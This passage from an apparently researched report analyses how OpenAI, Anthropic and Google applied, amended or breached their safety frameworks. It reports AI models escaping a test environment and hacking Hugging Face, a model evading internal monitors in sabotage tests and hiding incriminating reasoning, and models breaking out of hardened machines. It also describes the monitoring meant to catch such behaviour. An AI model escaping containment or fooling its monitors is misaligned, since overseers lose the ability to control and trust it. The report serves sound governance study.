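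Part of the problem goes back to 2025, when OpenAI removed long-range autonomy from its formally tracked areas. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, objected that autonomy was emerging too quickly to be left as a research topic. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a reading that made a firm requirement in a tracked area depend on an ability the company had not yet learned to measure.

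### What was secret, and for how long?

The comparison with surveillance law is fairly weak on secrecy. The US government kept its reading of "relevant" from the public for seven years, while OpenAI published its reading on the day it released the model, and critics were disputing it within a week. OpenAI also included the note and admitted the weakness of its monitoring, though it could have left both out of the system card.

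The timing is less favourable to OpenAI than it first appears, because the disputed requirement concerns internal use. OpenAI said that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and diagnose its test results. The company had therefore presumably been acting on its reading, or at least acting without the safeguards, before anyone outside could read the note. The framework leaves open whether this early use was "large-scale". One added phrase would have made the framework clear enough, and the Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

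Outsiders also know very little about how OpenAI arrived at its reading. The company called it "our intended meaning" but published no drafts or discussions from 2025 to show this. It did not say who noticed the ambiguity, when they noticed it, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group argued for the stricter sense. These details matter because OpenAI's note is consistent with at least two plausible histories. The drafters may have had the narrower meaning in mind all along and expressed it badly. Or staff may have discovered shortly before the launch that the model would not meet the requirement, and then looked for a meaning that it would meet. When the NSA told the FISC that it had understood "archived" data in an unexpected way, a judge could at least demand an explanation and restrict the agency's searches until he was satisfied.

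Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's later account of the case and classifies it as "evading the rules" rather than ignoring or changing them. She reports that two commentators, one of them the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, also found the wording unambiguous. Both commented after the dispute had begun, so their views are weaker evidence of what outsiders expected than the April 2025 footnote is.

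The case is therefore a borderline private reinterpretation. OpenAI did not change the text or announce its reading before the internal use that the text governs. Some outsiders expected the strict meaning, but at least one careful reader had been unsure, so OpenAI's reading was not wholly unexpected. If OpenAI adopted that reading only after finding that it had missed the requirement, "breach" would be the better word.

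### After the dispute

No court or regulator has publicly chosen between the readings. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. No action over the model appears to have become public since. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a developer releases a model.

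OpenAI said in the system card that it would state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. It still used version 2, with the disputed wording, when it classified Astra in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed which document counts under California law by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework. The new framework repeats the definition of a High cybersecurity model almost word for word under the name "Tier 2", but does not require misalignment safeguards for such models during large-scale internal deployment. It promises more generally to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control over a model as "exploratory". OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework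 "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the disputed sentence is still a public commitment. But a watchdog trying to enforce it through SB 53 would now have to explain why a sentence missing from the designated framework is legally binding.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. This question was harder for OpenAI than the one in February, because OpenAI's own reading of its framework requires misalignment safeguards for a High model with long-range autonomy.

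By then, OpenAI had also learned more about the limits of its tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and built new tests from what it had learned. Neither episode shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier, but they suggest that the proxies OpenAI relied on in February could easily have missed it.

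## What did "halt further development" mean when a model reached the highest risk level?

The February dispute was about safeguards at the High level. The Preparedness Framework is much blunter about the Critical level. If a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company paused some work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical.

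### A standard that OpenAI had not written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, allowed the company to develop a model further only if the model's risk was "high" or below once safeguards were in place. If a model still scored "critical", OpenAI had to stop developing it until better safeguards lowered the score. Under version 2, from April 2025, development can instead resume once the company has specified standards, which could mean simply writing them down.

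Version 2 does not include those standards. An appendix describes the safeguards and security controls for High models over several pages, but it has no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI apparently meant to fill this gap in time, since it wrote in 2025 that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any of its models became Critical. But it was still applying the 2025 version when it classified Astra. OpenAI had not promised an update, so it did not break its word, but it had to work out how to handle a Critical model while it was already training one.

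The framework also requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which partly makes up for the weakness of "specified". The two rules fit together fairly well if OpenAI must stop until it has a standard and may then continue only with working safeguards.

### From the July incident to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Four days later, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold.

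OpenAI slowed its research straight after the incident. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had not been involved in the incident. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

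On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold, while some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

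OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

The two-week pause may have had little to do with the instruction to halt. OpenAI did not give the pause's exact dates in these announcements, but wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. If the pause began within a few days of the disclosure on 21 July, it was over by about 7 August, when OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical. However, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

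### Which models were Critical?

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that, on a plain reading, the models in the July incident met the threshold. They had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he saw how OpenAI could disagree, because to cover "all severity levels" a model might need to show that it could exploit the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

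This objection applies only to the part of the threshold about exploits. The part about attacks mentions neither severity nor "many" systems, and nobody had told the July models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target or that the attack was not "novel".

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. All three critics work for groups that campaign on AI policy, and they relied on early public accounts. Still, their question was reasonable, because the answer determined whether OpenAI had to halt development in July.

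OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 7 August the company said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which answered part of the question. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was placing at the Critical level, which implies it had not put the research model there. OpenAI did not explain why in any of these statements. In practice, it may have come closer to halting development of the research model than of Astra, because it quarantined the research model's weights, the files that make up the trained model.

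OpenAI published more evidence for its rating of Astra. In tests led by experts, the model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control, which is close to the kind of evidence Johnston thought the threshold might require. But a browser and an operating system are only two products, even if they run on many machines. OpenAI did not explain what it counts as "many", or why these were "critical systems".

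*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security lab Irregular, was more mixed. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but solved none of the hardest challenges. Irregular concluded that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A developer that wanted to rate Astra below Critical could have relied on that conclusion.

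Other results from Irregular support the rating. In its tests of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular also concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets.

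However, Astra was hardly any better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, scoring 52 per cent against 51. Irregular compared Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results do not help to classify the research model from July.

OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra was not Critical, but it chose the broader reading of the threshold, which gave it more duties. This is evidence against the idea that a developer will always read its own words in the way that suits it. The strength of that evidence depends on what those duties turned out to be.

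### Halting, pausing and pacing

Two news organisations understood the instruction differently. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had committed to pausing development of a model once it became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the company to "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards. These accounts are useful evidence of what outsiders expected, since neither reporter had an obvious reason to favour OpenAI. Fortune's is closer to the text, which says "halt".

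There is nevertheless a good argument that OpenAI complied. The instruction to halt applies only until the company has specified its standards. By 7 August, OpenAI was separating work on Astra that met its new security requirements from work that did not, so it must have specified at least some requirements. If those amounted to a Critical standard, the halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. From then on, OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards during development, and stopping each piece of work until it meets the requirements is a sensible way to do that.

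This reading also makes practical sense, because "development" includes the training that makes a model safer and the tests that show whether its safeguards work. A company that stopped all of it might never learn how to continue safely. OpenAI says it prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects into the more secure environments.

The argument that OpenAI did not comply starts with the ordinary meaning of "halt". The company wrote that it would halt further development, when it could have written that it would pause any work without adequate safeguards. While Astra's status was in doubt, it continued some training that was not safety work, and it restarted its largest run before announcing the final rating.

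It is also doubtful that OpenAI had specified a Critical standard at the time. On 18 August, it wrote that in the weeks since the incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it did not say when it finished defining them. It described many of these requirements publicly, but did not present them as the Critical standard or publish anything comparable to the appendix for High models. On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". If "specified" means written in a form that staff and outsiders can check, the company seems to have resumed development too early.

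Before OpenAI resumes development of a model rated Critical for biological weapons or AI self-improvement, it has to specify "safeguards and security controls." For a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, it has to specify only "standards" for those safeguards and controls. The difference may be a drafting mistake, but it makes the cybersecurity condition easier to meet, because a company can write a standard for a safeguard before designing the safeguard.

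It is also unclear when the instruction took effect. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it does not make clear whether a forecast also triggers the halt. If only a confirmed rating does, the duty to halt began on 1 September. By then, OpenAI had its new requirements and had already restarted the large run, so the instruction would have had no effect. OpenAI did not openly rely on this reading, and it acted in August on a mere possibility, which was more cautious than the reading would have required.

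On balance, OpenAI can defend what it did under the framework's wording, but mainly because the word "specified" takes away most of the force of "halt". A careful reader could have noticed this in 2025. Most people would probably have expected a rule to halt development to stop the company from training the model, at least for a while.

### Were the safeguards in place?

The safeguards were substantial. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted stored copies of the model and tightened access to them. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and wider internal use began with a period of restricted access.

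OpenAI monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. The system alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and for the most serious alerts they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Together with the delayed training runs, this is strong evidence that the Critical rating placed a real burden on OpenAI.

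Before the release, OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some of its evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

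However, the monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. These tests don't show that it would try to evade monitoring on its own.

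Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable in every setting. All of this shows how much judgement it took to apply the word "sufficiently", especially to a model that OpenAI considered capable of an unprecedented kind of harm, though it does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

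### What OpenAI left unexplained

OpenAI announced its main steps on Astra as it took them, or within a few weeks. The public learned of both the first warning and the final rating before the release. In this respect, Astra differs from the telephone records programme, which the government hid for years.

But OpenAI did not explain how these steps satisfied the instruction to halt. In its announcements on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it did not quote the instruction or say how it interpreted it. In the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" and that the company paused work until the work complied. That describes the rule on safeguards during development, not the one on halting. Outsiders could see what OpenAI was doing but had to guess how it interpreted the commitment.

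This makes the case a partial private reinterpretation. Fortune's account suggests that some people expected a complete stop, but OpenAI applied the rule more narrowly without saying so first. Those who expected only a slowdown saw roughly that. OpenAI could have removed the doubt with one sentence in the August announcements, such as "we read 'halt' as applying only to work that does not meet the new requirements".

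OpenAI preferred to call what it was doing "pacing". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a more anodyne term that all the leading AI companies had adopted, and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. "Pacing" may well describe OpenAI's conduct more accurately than "halting", but it is much harder to hold a company to, since a company can say it is pacing its work at almost any speed.

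Competition is one reason a company might prefer slowing down to halting. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and Axios quoted its argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. That is a serious argument for changing a promise to halt, but a weaker one for keeping the wording and applying it as a promise to slow down, because readers of the framework would not know that anything had changed.

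### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together and reflect what future models can do. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that day of "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026. *Safety*, its list of safety news, shows several related announcements between 7 October and 9 November, including a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and an update to the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave. Those announcements do not include a new Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 instruction on what happens when a model becomes Critical therefore still stands.

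OpenAI has instead described its newer practices in separate publications. On 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This requirement would cover more models than the instruction to halt, because it does not depend on a Critical rating, and it would produce a written argument that others could examine. But OpenAI presented it as an early guideline, and published it a month after restarting its own largest run.

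On 23 October, eight weeks after that restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company contains models during training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new defences, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. Publishing these weaknesses is useful to other developers, but it also suggests that the security standard for Critical models was still changing well after the company had first relied on it. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and describes protections at each stage from research to public release.

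Outsiders can learn a good deal about OpenAI's current practice from these publications, but the publications do not amend the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designated under California law in May, does not amend it either. In that document, OpenAI repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word as "Tier 3" but omits the instruction to halt, so a regulator could not enforce that instruction through it. Instead, a model may go on to further development and internal use if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

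The Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt also applies to models rated Critical in biology and chemistry or in AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not added a Critical standard for either category to the framework.

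## What other cases are documented, and which were reinterpretations?

The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra both concerned a passage that OpenAI applied without changing it. In several of the other accusations against AI developers, the developer changed the text, sometimes only days before the old wording would have applied.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard it had never used before. ASL-3 requires defences against misuse of the model for weapons and against theft of its weights. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 needed these defences, but *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". Anthropic therefore read its capability threshold strictly, but eight days before the release it had narrowed the protections that threshold required.

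Anthropic changed its standard for insider risk in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.1, it promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it promised controls only against "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anyone who had this access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as "sophisticated" and fell outside the standard.

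"Sophisticated" normally describes skill, but here it describes access. An engineer with the right permissions counts as sophisticated even if unskilled, while a skilled hacker in the finance department may not. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the change.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger from weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get by tricking its filters than through theft. If AI systems become able to automate research, the main worry is that they will sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft either. Anthropic added that relatively few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable case for worrying less about a rogue engineer, but it is less convincing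 about criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

This was an amendment, because Anthropic published the new text, with a marked-up copy, before it applied the standard, although its web page called the change "a minor revision". It is uncertain whether Anthropic complied with the old text before 14 May. It had to bring in ASL-3 protections, or equivalent temporary ones, once it could not rule out the dangerous capability. If it reached that point while the old footnote was in force, and its controls met only the new one, it was briefly in breach. An outsider would need to know when the company reached that point and what controls it had at the time to settle this.

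Anthropic had dropped another promise seven weeks before the release. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below, so it would have to define ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It chose this over defining all the later levels at once because those definitions would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". The promise would have stopped the company from building increasingly dangerous models before deciding what to look for next. Version 2.1 removed it on 31 March 2025. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not fall into clearly separate levels, and committed to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

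The change attracted attention on the day Opus 4 came out, when the newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, including the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is approaching the next level, and that the new policy did not include them.

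Obsolete also had to add a clarification to its article, saying that Anthropic's web page did not mention that the company had dropped the promise, but that a marked-up document linked from it discussed the change. This too was an amendment, though few people were likely to see the announcement.

### What OpenAI removed in April 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a dangerous capability and rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 dropped the category, and OpenAI announced the change publicly. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Version 2 covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

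Persuasion does not obviously meet the last condition, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that people persuaded by a model may not want to undo the harm. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, which is hard to test before release. Either way, OpenAI changed its text publicly, and critics were discussing it the next day.

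The company was less open about fine-tuning, which is extra training that can make a model better at a narrow task such as hacking. In the old framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, noticed that version 2 no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He welcomed the update overall but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warns readers not to rely on the framework's own list of changes, because it is incomplete.

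According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored its promises about outside audits and fine-tuned versions while they were in force. If so, the company broke the commitment on fine-tuned versions before amending it, and the amendment does not excuse the earlier tests.

Critics also attacked the passage that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supported the passage because OpenAI would have to announce that it was using it. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar footnote, in which the company promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would press the US government to regulate. A developer that uses such a clause does not reinterpret its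 policy, because the text already allows it to do less, so the time to object is when the developer adds the clause.

### Anthropic's rewrite in 2026

Anthropic made its largest amendment in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause if it could not protect a model adequately. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and so had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, although it believed the model had not reached the threshold that would have required a similar argument.

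When it explained the rewrite, Anthropic said that thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models also exist by the time such studies end.

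Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels on its own. According to a RAND report it cited, stopping the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". The levels were still largely undefined, so Anthropic could have defined their safeguards as whatever it already did, which would have been close to private reinterpretation. It said that defining them "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve" would undermine the spirit of the policy, and gave up the promise instead.

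Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi was unhappy that the company had more or less given up on hard commitments, but wrote that "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Under this report's definition, what he calls breaking is an amendment, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons for the change.

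Readers soon found that one threshold in the new policy was ambiguous. A model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This could mean that overall AI progress went twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive. On 2 April, five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic published a new version stating that the threshold referred to overall progress.

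That reading is more lenient towards Anthropic, because overall progress also depends on computing power. In its earlier policy, the company estimated that AI had advanced by a factor of about 35 a year:

- 4.2 from more computing power
- 2.8 from better algorithms
- 3 from improvements made after the main training

Two years of progress in one would mean a factor of 35 × 35, or about 1,200. If computing power still grew by only a factor of 4.2, the other two sources would have to supply a factor of about 290 instead of their usual 8.4. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's post about the 2024 version of the threshold, says these two sources would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that.

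From the comparison with surveillance law, one would expect a developer to choose the reading that suits it. But Anthropic published its choice, named the reading it had rejected, and credited readers with spotting the problem, so anyone who thought the threshold was now too high could say so.

### What counts as a frontier model or a release?

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, according to Fortune. In the same week, the company renewed its promise to publish its findings with each frontier model. Whether that promise covered GPT-4.1 depended on what "frontier" meant, and version 2 of the framework gave only examples, the reasoning models o1 and o3.

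In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most advanced that exist. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, and a report on a weaker model would probably reveal little about new dangers. But when OpenAI promised to continue publishing reports, it listed earlier releases it had reported on, including the smaller model o3-mini and Operator, a product that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. Most people reading that list would expect a report on GPT-4.1 too. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the framework's focus on frontier models because OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing evaluations.

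This is a borderline case of private reinterpretation. OpenAI applied its promise more narrowly than its own examples suggested and had not defined the word beforehand, but it stated its conclusion when it released the model. Outsiders could also see that there was no report.

Obsolete reported that Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report on its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that its first attempt, in April 2025, was light on details. The model was an "experimental" release at the time. If a promise to document new models covers only finished products, the report was not late. That reading would make sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but much less for a model that the public can already use, because the danger depends on who can use the model, not on what the developer calls the release. The case is best treated as disputed, because Google did eventually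 publish and the argument is about when its duty began.

A similar question came up at Anthropic in 2026. Its February policy required it to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its earlier risk assessment. According to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, the discussion was due immediately if the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days for some models that only its staff used. On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

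By then, Anthropic had already given the model to "a small set of external customers via a limited research access program". The post argues that this might have been a public deployment, in which case the discussion came late. Its author thinks Anthropic probably counted from either the later date when it shared the model with about 40 more organisations or the public announcement. Anthropic's reading fits ordinary language better, since few people would call a small research programme public. The fictional Larkfield's sale to 4,000 businesses was much harder to explain away.

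The 30-day rule is more awkward for Anthropic. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. If the rule applied from then, the deadline was 26 March and the company missed it by 12 days. But the rule covered only internal models that pose significant extra risk, and Anthropic decides which ones do. The case is disputed on both points. The critic concedes that much of the complaint is "nitpicking", and thinks it matters mainly as a sign that the company cannot follow a checklist.

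### Lapses that Anthropic reported

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses, three of them small breaches. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic said that none of the four lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

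The fourth lapse was a question of interpretation. Anthropic had replaced some of the tasks it used to test whether a model could work alone, and it acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring it to change the text first. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* initially rejected this explanation, arguing that there was no ambiguity because the company had set a score on five tasks as the real threshold and later described it as only an early warning.

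Another reader went through the documents and disagreed. The threshold was success on more than half of a class of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks were examples from that class. The critic withdrew the charge and apologised. The reader still thought that the five tasks made a poor early warning, and arithmetic supports this, since a model with an even chance on each task would pass two or fewer of the five half the time.

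Anthropic's reading was therefore probably right, but it was private until the company's own review. Under a rule in a later version of its policy, staff would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", and the company would aim to clarify the wording in its next update. This is more candid than having no rule, but it allows Anthropic to act on a reading before publishing it.

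Anthropic reported a much larger lapse in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could give "trusted users" a version with fewer safeguards, but only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided an equal level of protection. It also had to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's systems. This was a breach by oversight if nobody noticed that the filters were off, but a private reading if someone had decided that vetted contractors were trusted users. That reading would have been generous, given how large the group was.

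### The cases together

| Case | Original promise | What the developer did | How outsiders learned | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test rules, 2024 | Test every three months, with set methods and margins | Tested three days late and left out some methods | Company's review | Minor breaches |
| Anthropic, autonomy tasks, 2024 | Use the specified kind of task | Replaced the example tasks without changing the policy | Company's review | Private reinterpretation, probably correct |
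| Anthropic, ASL-4, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the promise | Changelog, then the press | Amendment |
| OpenAI, persuasion, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a dangerous capability | Removed the category | Company's announcement | Amendment |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Reportedly did not, then removed the promise | Critics compared the texts | Alleged breach, then amendment |
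| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Publish findings on each frontier model | Published no safety report | Missing report at release | Borderline private reinterpretation |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Publish safety documentation | Published it weeks after an "experimental" release | Missing report after release | Disputed |
| Anthropic, insiders, May 2025 | Protect against most insiders | Excluded those with access to weight systems | Changelog, eight days before use | Amendment |
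| Anthropic, policy rewrite, February 2026 | Pause if protections are inadequate | Replaced the promise with plans and goals | Company's announcement | Amendment |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | Publish a risk discussion on public deployment | Published after some customers had access | A critic compared the dates | Disputed |
| Anthropic, weapons filters, 2025–26 | Protect against persistent misuse | Left contractors' chats unfiltered for 11 months | Company's risk report | Probable breach |

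Four cases, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, are private reinterpretations of some kind, though most are borderline. They show that developers sometimes act on readings outsiders do not expect, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people outside a company can discuss only what they have noticed. Anyone can compare an amended text with the original or notice that a report is missing. But if managers agree in a meeting that a word does not apply to their new model, they may leave no public trace. If outsiders noticed every amendment but only one private reading in ten, for example, four known readings would mean about forty in total.

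The table is also a poor guide to which company behaves worst. Anthropic accounts for seven of the eleven rows, but three are there because it reported its own lapses and two more because it published changelogs, so a company that published neither would look better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi had a moderately better opinion of the company after reading the August report, on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody outside the company can check. The cases also come from only three of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so they are not a survey of the industry.

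The table also cannot show that developers' readings and rules drift in one direction, because critics rarely complain when a company becomes stricter. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found that version 2 had strengthened the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The table omits both changes because neither led to an accusation.

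About 133 million exchanges went through without the weapons filters before Anthropic disclosed the lapse, which gives some idea of how much can stay hidden. A decision about the meaning of one word would involve far fewer people and be much easier to miss.

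## What are the strongest objections to the comparison?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print for or against comparing AI developers' private readings of their safety commitments with secret readings of surveillance law. *The governance misspecification problem* comes closest. It applies Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park to the vocabulary of AI regulation, but it is about badly chosen words rather than hidden readings of them. The objections therefore have to come from legal philosophy and from the differences between the two practices.

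### A promise is not a statute

Officials who interpret a statute too broadly take a power that elected legislators did not give them. An AI developer wrote its own framework, in many cases before any law required one, so it does not seem to take anyone else's authority when it interprets that framework loosely.

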